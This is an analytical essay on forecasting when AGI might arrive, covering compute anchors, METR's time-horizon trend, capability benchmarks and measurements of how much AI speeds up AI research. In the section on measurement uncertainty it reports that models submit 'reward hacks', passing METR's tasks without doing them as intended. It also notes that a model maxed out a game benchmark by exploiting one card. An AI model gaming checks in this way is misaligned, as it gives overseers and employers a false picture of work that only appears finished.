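Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and training runs use computation so differently that we can infer little about how much a training run needs from how much a brain uses. Moravec's failed forecast had relied on a similar comparison. Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find a better method long before anyone could afford the expensive one.

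Defenders replied that the estimate is a soft upper bound, because AGI should arrive by the time developers can afford to train one enormous model by brute force, and better methods could only bring it sooner. Yudkowsky answered that a date cannot be both an upper bound and a median, so if better methods are likely to arrive first, the median should be earlier than 2050. Cotra did allow for better methods in the long term, where she thought the model's probabilities were too low, but she also thought they were too high in the short term, because regulation or other bottlenecks could delay AGI.

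According to Astral Codex Ten, no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky predicted has appeared so far, and progress has stayed smooth and measurable, as Cotra expected. But Yudkowsky was right that 2050 looked too late, either because deep learning would pay off sooner than Cotra thought or because researchers would find something else. The first explanation now looks more likely.

The retrospective is less convincing when it argues that the short-horizon anchor is refuted by models already completing tasks that take people minutes or hours. The effective horizon is different from the length of task a model can finish. Models that learn largely by predicting the next word can finish tasks that take people hours, which is some evidence that training a model for long tasks does not require equally long waits for feedback.

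### The direct approach

Cotra fixed the size of the model and then worked out how much data it needed. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed in their "Chinchilla" work that the best amount of data grows in proportion to model size, N, rather than as N^0.8. This finding let developers train better models with the same compute, but it raised Cotra's requirement because a model of fixed size now needed more data.

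Matthew Barnett avoided this problem in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023) by fixing the quality of the output instead. Epoch AI developed his method as the "direct approach". A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, a word or part of one. As compute grows, loss falls towards a floor, which the method takes to be the unpredictability of human text itself. Call the remaining distance to the floor g. After reading k tokens, an ideal judge has gathered on average k × g units of evidence about whether a model wrote them. Reaching odds of ten to one takes ln 10, or 2.3 units, so

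k = 2.3/g

Once k exceeds the length of a scientific paper, the judge cannot reliably tell from one paper whether a model or a scientist wrote it. A model whose papers pass as a talented scientist's has presumably learned to do the science. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, calls this idea elegant.

The compute requirement depends heavily on the judge. Under the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, a training run of 6×10²³ operations gives a g of about 0.24, and an ideal judge can identify the model after about ten tokens. To escape identification by that judge over a 10,000-token paper, the model's g must fall to 0.00023. Since g is inversely proportional to about the 0.15 power of compute, that would take roughly 10⁴³ operations. If human judges need 50 times as much text as an ideal one, g can be 50 times larger and the requirement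 drops to about 10³². Sempere warns that scaling laws have many degrees of freedom, and extrapolating one this far magnifies any error in the fit.

A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI* argues that the fitted floor is the best that one architecture can do with one kind of training on one body of text, and need not be related to human ability. This is a serious problem because, if human text is more predictable than the floor implies, a model could reach the floor and still be easy to tell from a person.

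Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses scaling laws to estimate the compute a model would need to pass for a human author. This is an upper bound on the compute required, because a model could do useful research without passing for a human author. In the discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*, Barnett gives his own estimate, which centres on 10³² operations with 2023 algorithms and has a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude.

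Combining that estimate with the previous section's projection gives dates. If the leading run at the end of 2026 uses 5×10²⁶ operations and algorithms have improved 3x a year since mid-2023, the run is equivalent to 2.3×10²⁸ operations at 2023 efficiency. Effective compute then grows 7.8x a year, or more slowly after 2029 if spending levels off and algorithmic progress slows in proportion.

| Requirement, 2023 algorithms | Date without a slowdown | Date with a slowdown after 2029 |
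|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ | 2027 | 2027 |
| 10³² | Early 2031 | Late 2031 |
| 10³⁵ | Mid-2034 | Early 2039 |

If efficiency grew 10x a year, the date in the middle row would move up to early 2028. The calculation assumes that enough compute produces AGI, and many forecasters reject that premise. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaced Epoch AI's inputs with those of participants in a forecasting tournament. The model still predicted transformative AI by 2070, although the same participants gave that outcome less than a 20% chance.

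### How much data a skill takes

The requirement would fall sharply if machines learned as much from each example as people do. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight because models had always needed more practice than people to learn the same task.

Whether people learn from less data than language models depends on what counts as data. In the discussion of Cotra's 2022 update, one commenter put human language experience at the equivalent of a few billion tokens, at most a hundredth of what a large language model reads. But the senses supply much more than words. At a million bits a second, a person takes in 10¹⁵ bits over 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens, at 20 bits each, takes in 3×10¹⁴ bits, about a third as much.

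But much of what the eyes take in is redundant, and Helen Keller mastered language without sight or hearing, which suggests vision explains only part of the human advantage. Children also learn from a carefully ordered curriculum, while developers have trained models on a jumble of internet text. If that explains much of the gap, better data could narrow it without a new algorithm.

Slow learning matters most where data are scarce. A developer can collect vast amounts of public code but has few examples of how a particular company handles its accounts. If a model could learn such a job in a few weeks, its developer would not have to anticipate the job during training.

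### Whether models can learn during use

Today's systems learn after release mainly by keeping information in their context (the text they can see while working) or in a separate memory. Changing a model's weights after deployment is still under research, according to Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) describe their *Continual Learning Bench*, which covers six fields including software engineering, as the first high-quality benchmark for improvement through experience.

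In 2022 Cotra wrote that it would be evidence of efficient learning if a model trained on various video games learned to play an unfamiliar one decently after a few hours. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is close to that test. Players have to work out small interactive environments for themselves, and are scored on how few actions they need. The best score was 0.5% at release. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments.

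Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra with about 500 members of the public and reports that, with this harness, it needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. This harness also cost less to use, at $19,000 against $26,000 for the standard one, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Since the model was the same, many of its failures on the standard harness probably came from losing what it had already worked out.

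This is strong evidence that models can now quickly learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar environment, but weaker evidence that they can build up skill over weeks. Developers may also have trained models on similar puzzles once the format was public, which outsiders can't easily check.

In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported much less learning. Its test, EBR-bench, has models play the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game, 10 or 30 times. They receive the rulebook and a card database, can take notes, and know that only the last fifth of their attempts count. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement with practice, and all finished far below an expert who completed 20 of the 21 objectives.

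The models made the same mistakes repeatedly. In this game, damage uses up a player's cards, which shortens the day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round to damage, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. The models also tried few of the available decks, even though the choice of deck can double the maximum score. A strategy guide raised scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although Epoch AI later found a larger gain with more specific instructions. The human baseline is a single experienced player, and the models might do better with other software.

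In October, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the benchmark now bans. The July conclusion that models play this game badly is therefore out of date. These scores don't show whether Astra learns from practice, because they could have come from spotting a good strategy at the start. The test for learning is whether later attempts score higher than earlier ones.

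### Whether AGI needs a new learning algorithm

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks scaling up language models will not produce human-level intelligence. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he noted that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. He attributes this to a model of how the world works, which people learn mostly by observation and use to plan and to predict the results of their actions. He wants machines to learn such models from video and other sensory data by predicting the important features of what comes next and ignoring unpredictable detail.

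Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, is more optimistic about current methods. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put AGI about a decade away, partly because models cannot retain what a user teaches them. He also criticised reinforcement learning because it rewards or penalises every step of a long attempt according to the final result, even steps that did not affect it. This is a form of Cotra's horizon problem. Karpathy expects researchers to solve these problems, but slowly.

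Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies brain-like AI, argues in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that language models owe much of their ability to imitating people who had already worked things out, whereas human brains can develop whole new fields without anyone to imitate. He expects AGI to come from a different learning algorithm, closer to the brain's, that would need far less compute than today's largest training runs. If he is right, the lifetime anchor is roughly correct and the hardware already exists. When AGI arrives would then depend on when someone finds the algorithm, and compute trends would be almost no help in predicting that.

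Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results, which came after all three statements, weaken the claim that current models cannot learn anything new during use. But the results are consistent with Karpathy's complaint about lasting memory and Byrnes's about open-ended discovery.

For a forecaster, the main disagreement is whether a new algorithm is an alternative route to AGI or the only one. Suppose scaling current methods has a 50% chance of producing AGI by 2035, and a new algorithm independently has a 20% chance. The combined chance is 60% if either can succeed alone, but only 20% if AGI requires the new algorithm.

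If AI models remain unable to learn on the job, that would delay AGI more than automated coding, because developers can generate many programming tasks and check the answers by computer. When Cotra shortened her forecast in 2022, she made the related argument that slow-learning models might still automate most of AI research, and the faster research could then produce an efficient learner. In her simplified example, human researchers would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, but only one if AI made their field progress ten times faster.

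## Extending measured capability trends

Forecasters who doubt that anyone can estimate how much compute AGI requires can instead extend trends in what AI systems can do. The best-known trend is in METR's time horizon, which rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names, a nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Professionals with about five years' experience spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 timed attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the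 times taken in successful attempts. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

Each model then tried each task about eight times, and software marked every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The chance is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The exponent β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, an 80% chance at 3.1 hours requires (3.1/16)^β = ¼, so β is about 0.84. On the same curve, the model has a 13% chance of success on a 160-hour task.

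METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust the slope more than any single model's horizon, because a suite with easy tasks lengthens every model's horizon together.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish them much faster. A model may have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new measurements, reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems don't add up to a thousand-hour task, because a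 thousand people could each do one.

### The series and its doubling time

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. The GPT-2 figure below comes from the original suite, and the other figures come from the new one.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
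| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (evaluation) | At least 16 hours |

With the new suite, METR (2026) found that the doubling time for time horizons was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Some of the apparent acceleration comes from changing the tasks. The old suite gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, more than an hour less than the new one. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) used the old suite and found doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

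METR's most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, and the earlier plot had shown time horizons doubling every four months. Four months is a sensible central doubling time for a forecast, with 89 days as the fast case and 196 days as the slow case.

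### Extrapolating to a year of work

A person works about 2,000 hours a year. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 takes log₂(2,000/16), or 7.0 doublings, and going from 3.1 hours to 2,000 takes 9.3. In the table, the doublings start from March 2026.

| Doubling time | 50% success, from 16 hours | 80% success, from 3.1 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20 months (late 2027) | 27 months (mid-2028) |
| 4 months | 28 months (mid-2028) | 37 months (spring 2029) |
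| 196 days | 45 months (end of 2029) | 60 months (early 2031) |

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as 4 hours instead of 3.1. Starting from 4 hours would make the middle date in the right-hand column about six weeks earlier.

Nobody has shown that a year is the right horizon length to use. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a month, or 167 working hours, partly because new employees begin to produce enough to justify their pay after about that long. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 50% horizon of one month arrives in spring 2027, more than a year before a horizon of one year. The AI Futures Project's dates for an automated coder also depend heavily on the horizon length chosen.

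A year-long horizon may be too strict a requirement, because a company can split a year-long project into shorter jobs, as managers do with people, so AI might transform a field well before its horizon reaches a year. The requirement may also be too lenient, because a model with a year-long horizon on software tasks would not be AGI if it could manage only an hour of some other kind of work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and computer use, but starting from different levels. A field whose horizon is a hundred times shorter than software's is 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years at the central rate.

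### Uncertainty in the measurements

The starting point of 16 hours is at the edge of what the suite could measure. Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 long tasks, and METR had timed people on only five of them. METR published the suite in January, and the progress report for February already called it "nearly saturated" (METR, 2026). Once a model passes most of the long tasks, its horizon depends on a handful of failures. For Claude Opus 4.6, Planned Obsolescence gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans 3.6 doublings, or 15 months of progress at the central rate. Small statistical decisions also matter more now. In March, METR (2026) corrected a single modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent horizons by up to 20%.

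The doubling time is much more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without assuming that METR knew exactly how long the tasks take humans, and doubling times never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift a forecast by about five months. One bias remains untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, it recorded those tasks as shorter than they would be for a typical professional, and true horizons have grown faster than the published ones.

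Cheating is harder to deal with. METR checks for "reward hacks", attempts in which a model gets a passing score without doing the task as intended. In June 2026 METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored such attempts. The difference between 11 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress. Counting every reward hack as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have been able to finish the task as intended. But the low figure is safer for forecasting useful work, because an employer gets nothing from a job that only appears finished.

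### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike most jobs. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both. This suggests that a forecast for messier work would have later dates but the same rate of improvement.

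The choice of human comparison has a similar effect. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models performed as the contractors' times would predict. A horizon of 16 hours, measured by how long a newcomer takes, could therefore be only one to three hours when measured by how long an experienced employee takes. Replacing the employee would take another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings of the horizon, or 9 to 17 months.

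Data from inside AI companies suggest a larger gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam calculates that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and about nine minutes at Google. The benchmark trend implies a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's. That is five doublings, so real work would lag the benchmark by 20 months even if both grew equally fast.

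Naam argues that they don't, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. But the result depends on the success rate. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's figures, with three hours and six hours as rough midpoints, gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 55 minutes | About 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 17 minutes |

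The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. This is a rough calculation from two points a month, and 17 minutes lies far outside the range of the data, although it is close to Naam's figure. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If the pattern is real, AI is becoming useful on longer jobs faster than it is becoming dependable on short ones. That favours earlier dates for work that someone can check easily than for work that has to be right the first time.

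Judgement may lag even further. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, is harder to use on tasks where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. AGI would have to be good at choosing research directions, which is a task of this kind.

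### How success falls with task length

Most employers need far better than 50% reliability. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, so a forecaster has to infer it from a curve.

Toby Ord proposed the simplest one. He treats a long task as a chain of steps and supposes that a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of it. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

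p = 2^(−t/h)

A task twice as long as the horizon has a 25% chance of success, and one three times as long has a 12.5% chance. Doubling the horizon means halving the failure rate per unit of task time.

Gus Hamilton's alternative lets the failure rate fall as the task goes on. It raises t/h to a power κ, giving p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ). When κ is below 1, a model that has completed the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next minute. The table applies both formulas to Mythos Preview, again taking its 50% horizon as 16 hours, and sets κ and β to match its 80% horizon of 3.1 hours.

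| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord: constant failure rate | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 0.1% |
| Hamilton: falling failure rate, κ = 0.69 | 3.1 hours | 2 minutes | 3% |
| METR: logistic, β = 0.84 | 3.1 hours | 4 minutes | 13% |

On Ord's curve, the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, because the curve has no exponent to adjust. Kwa and colleagues found that it was between a quarter and a sixth, so the failure rate seems to fall as a task goes on, as Hamilton supposes.

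The falling failure rate could come from differences in difficulty between tasks rather than from models becoming more careful as they work. GPT-5 always failed some two-hour tasks and always passed others, which suggests that the tasks differ in difficulty. Even if each task had its own constant failure rate, models would tend to fail the hard tasks early, leaving the easier ones, so the average rate would fall.

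The curves differ most at high reliability. If horizons double every four months, the 99% horizon trails the 50% horizon by two years on Ord's curve and by almost three on Hamilton's. The forecast date for AI that can do a year's work with 99% reliability would then be in the early 2030s, even if the 50% trend continued uninterrupted.

### Whether each doubling takes the same time

Extending the straight line on METR's chart means assuming that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks is as easy as going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks. Some forecasters expect later doublings to be easier, because the skills needed to plan and correct a month of work may also be enough for a year. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AGI could technically have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling would never reach.

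Small changes in the doubling time can shift the forecast by many months. If every doubling takes four months, the 50% horizon reaches 2,000 hours in 28 months. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in 21 months and becomes infinite after 40. If each takes 10% longer, it reaches 2,000 hours in 38 months. METR compared several curves for models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but most of the growth at horizons longer than an hour has happened since then.

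Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models crossed this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR's 89-day trend includes part of that period. The trend may therefore overstate how fast progress will be on longer tasks.

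Later models suggest a doubling time closer to four months than to 89 days, though this comparison uses only two of them. The horizon grew from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 113 days. If METR's March correction lowered the later figure by the full 20%, the doubling time was 130 days.

Growth in time horizons could also slow for reasons unrelated to the tasks. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. Developers could multiply that share quickly while it was small, but it cannot exceed the whole budget. The slowdown in total compute growth that Whitfill and colleagues modelled would come later and last longer. How much software improvements could offset it depends on how much they contributed to past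 growth in horizons.

### Capability indexes and saturated benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does not depend on any one suite of tasks. The leading score rises 14 points a year in Epoch AI's own series, and iXBT reports a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the two rates imply doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months. The 9.3 doublings needed to reach a time horizon of one working year equal about 47 points, which would take 3.3 years at Epoch AI's rate.

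The agreement with METR's trend is limited evidence because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured. The index can estimate horizons for newer models, but it cannot confirm that the relationship still holds for them. Both measures also rely mostly on tasks with checkable answers. No ECI score corresponds to AGI, so without a conversion to some other measure, the index can show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down but not when AGI will arrive.

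The index may reflect an acceleration at one company. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Naam attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to catching up with its rivals, which would not raise the leading score. This evidence does not justify doubling the forecast growth rate for the whole frontier.

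Single benchmarks are worse guides, because a score stops at 100%. A forecaster can extend the curve to the date when models will pass the test, but not beyond it. Even hard tests now stay hard for only months. Models nearly saturated METR's enlarged suite within weeks of its release, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to well over 50% within six months. These results count against any forecast that depends on models failing a particular test for years. They are weaker evidence that AGI is close, since developers can train models for a type of problem once they know that people are measuring it.

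### Extending company revenue

Revenue reflects the messy work that benchmarks leave out, because customers pay only for what they find useful. An AI company that earns $60 billion a year and triples its revenue annually would reach $10 trillion a year, about a twelfth of today's world output, in 4.7 years. If its revenue only doubled annually, it would take 7.4 years. A company earning that much would almost certainly have automated a large share of paid work, so the extrapolation gives a rough date for transformative AI.

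Revenue is much weaker evidence about AGI. Competition could push prices down so far that AI does most cognitive work for modest revenue, or a company could earn trillions from systems that still cannot do some jobs. Revenue also excludes AI companies' use of their own systems. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a 250-day working year. A system kept for a laboratory's own research could become AGI before it earned any revenue.

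Tripling also gets harder to sustain as revenue grows. Early revenue can come out of existing software and staff budgets, but going from $10 trillion to $30 trillion would bring revenue to about a quarter of today's world output. As with spending on compute, anyone who extends the curve that far is already assuming much faster economic growth.

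## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

A forecast in which AI speeds up AI research needs an estimate of how much it already does so. Thomas Kwa's model for METR uses an educated guess. The estimate also affects how to interpret past trends. If AI has barely helped so far, its future help will come on top of the growth rates that forecasters have measured. But if it has helped a lot, those rates already include part of the effect, and adding all of it would count some progress twice. In a note on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, METR describes the effect of better models on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link in the feedback loop.

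### From faster coding to faster progress

Published estimates range from a slowdown to an eightfold gain, partly because they measure different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that a typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

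Research speeds up less than coding does, because researchers also do other things. Suppose coding takes 40% of research time and becomes four times faster. By Amdahl's law, work that took an hour then takes 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7 hours, so research labour speeds up by 1/0.7, or about 1.4x. AI progress speeds up even less, because it also depends on compute. The table shows the effect on AI progress, using an exponent of 0.25 on labour and no change in experimental compute. The calculation assumes that without the speed-up, physical compute would grow 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x.

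| | Coding becomes 4x faster | All research work becomes 4x faster |
|---|---|---|
| Research labour | 1.43x | 4x |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.09x | 1.41x |
| Growth of effective compute | 1.04x | 1.17x |

A forecaster who treats a 4x gain in coding speed as a 4x gain in AI progress therefore overestimates the gain in progress by a factor of almost four. With an exponent of 0.35, the top of METR's range, the last figure in the table would be 1.25x.

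### Randomised trials

In early 2025, METR directly measured how AI affected the speed of experienced open-source developers. Sixteen developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026).

That result is for tools that developers have since replaced. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, a speed-up of 1.2x, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero.

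METR considers these estimates unreliable because the developers who expected the most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Leaving a single task out of a trial can hide a large speed-up. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a speed-up of 1.9x. If the developer leaves out the tenth, the trial would show no speed-up.

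METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to report their time. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it regards the trial as very weak evidence of how much more. Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure the speed of software tasks, which is only the first step in the calculation above.

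### What researchers report

Surveys let people keep using AI, but respondents have to imagine how they would have worked without it. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. It asked three questions about the value of their work, including how many copies of themselves without access to AI their team would need to replace them. The median answers to the three questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x, while the median answer to a separate question about speed was 3x.

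Part of the difference comes from tasks that people would have skipped without AI. In METR's example, someone spends 10% of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long to build by hand. That person can claim a speed-up of 3.9x (0.9 + 0.1 × 30) even if the website adds little to the project. The value figure is better for forecasting, though people find it harder to judge.

Respondents thought AI had raised the value of their work by 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and they expected 2.5x in March 2027. The upward trend is plausible, but respondents gave all three answers at once, so it depends on their memory and expectations.

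The sample is also weak. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and many other respondents came through its staff's contacts. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had misjudged AI's help in the past. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least 10x on two or more value questions. METR could see the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

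Anthropic's staff gave a higher estimate when the company polled 130 people across its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic published the result in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. The question covered projects that people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the optional websites, but Anthropic still expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) cites another finding from the system card, that only 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it.

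In METR's 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. The 4x speed-up that Anthropic's staff estimated would mean spending 75% less time on the same work. If they were wrong by the same amount, they actually saved 35%, a speed-up of 1.5x. Nobody knows whether people still misjudge AI's help by this much, but the possible correction is large enough to make 4x a poor central estimate.

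### What the laboratories count

Laboratories can also measure how much of their work AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The figure covers work that Claude carries out under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so outsiders have to trust both its definition of "leads" and the models' ratings.

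Amdahl's law requires a share of working time instead. If the 26% had once taken 26% of staff time and now took none, research labour would be 1.35 times as fast. But supervision takes time, and some of the work is new. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought they would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic had long put off this work, so counting it as four years saved would exaggerate the gain.

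How much time OpenAI's agents save on real research tasks depends on how often they succeed and how long people spend giving instructions and checking results. Suppose a researcher hands over a three-hour task, spends half an hour on instructions and checking, and must do the whole task by hand if the agent fails. At the 23% success rate that OpenAI reported for such tasks in March, the average speed-up is 1.07x, and at October's 46% it is 1.4x. If instructions and checking take an hour and a half, the researcher loses time on average even at 46%.

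These gains are compatible with Ramez Naam's more pessimistic reading of the same data, which concerns 80% reliability. But the agents did not always succeed on their own. Help Net Security reported in September that people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level of these measures that would trigger limits on automation.

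### Why automation can rise without doubling progress

The share of Anthropic's work that is automated can rise steeply without a sustained doubling of its pace of progress, partly because the remaining human work becomes the bottleneck. Anthropic says this has already happened with code review, and that its staff now have far more ideas and new tools than they can pursue.

The other reason is compute. Under the table's assumptions, doubling the growth of effective compute through research labour alone would require algorithms to improve 3.5 times as fast, and researchers would have to become about 140 times as productive to achieve that. With a labour exponent of 0.35, the requirement would still be 35 times. All published measures of uplift are far below both figures.

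Yet METR estimates that Anthropic's capability scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The table gives only 1.17x, even if the staff's 4x estimate is right. Either most of the acceleration has other causes, such as extra compute or catching up with rivals, or compute limits research less than METR's exponents imply. About a year of data is too little to tell which explanation is right or whether the faster pace will last.

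Research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, criticises the company's argument for overlooking this possibility.

### Agents working alone

Agents do best when someone has already defined success. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3x with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52x with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. The gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training.

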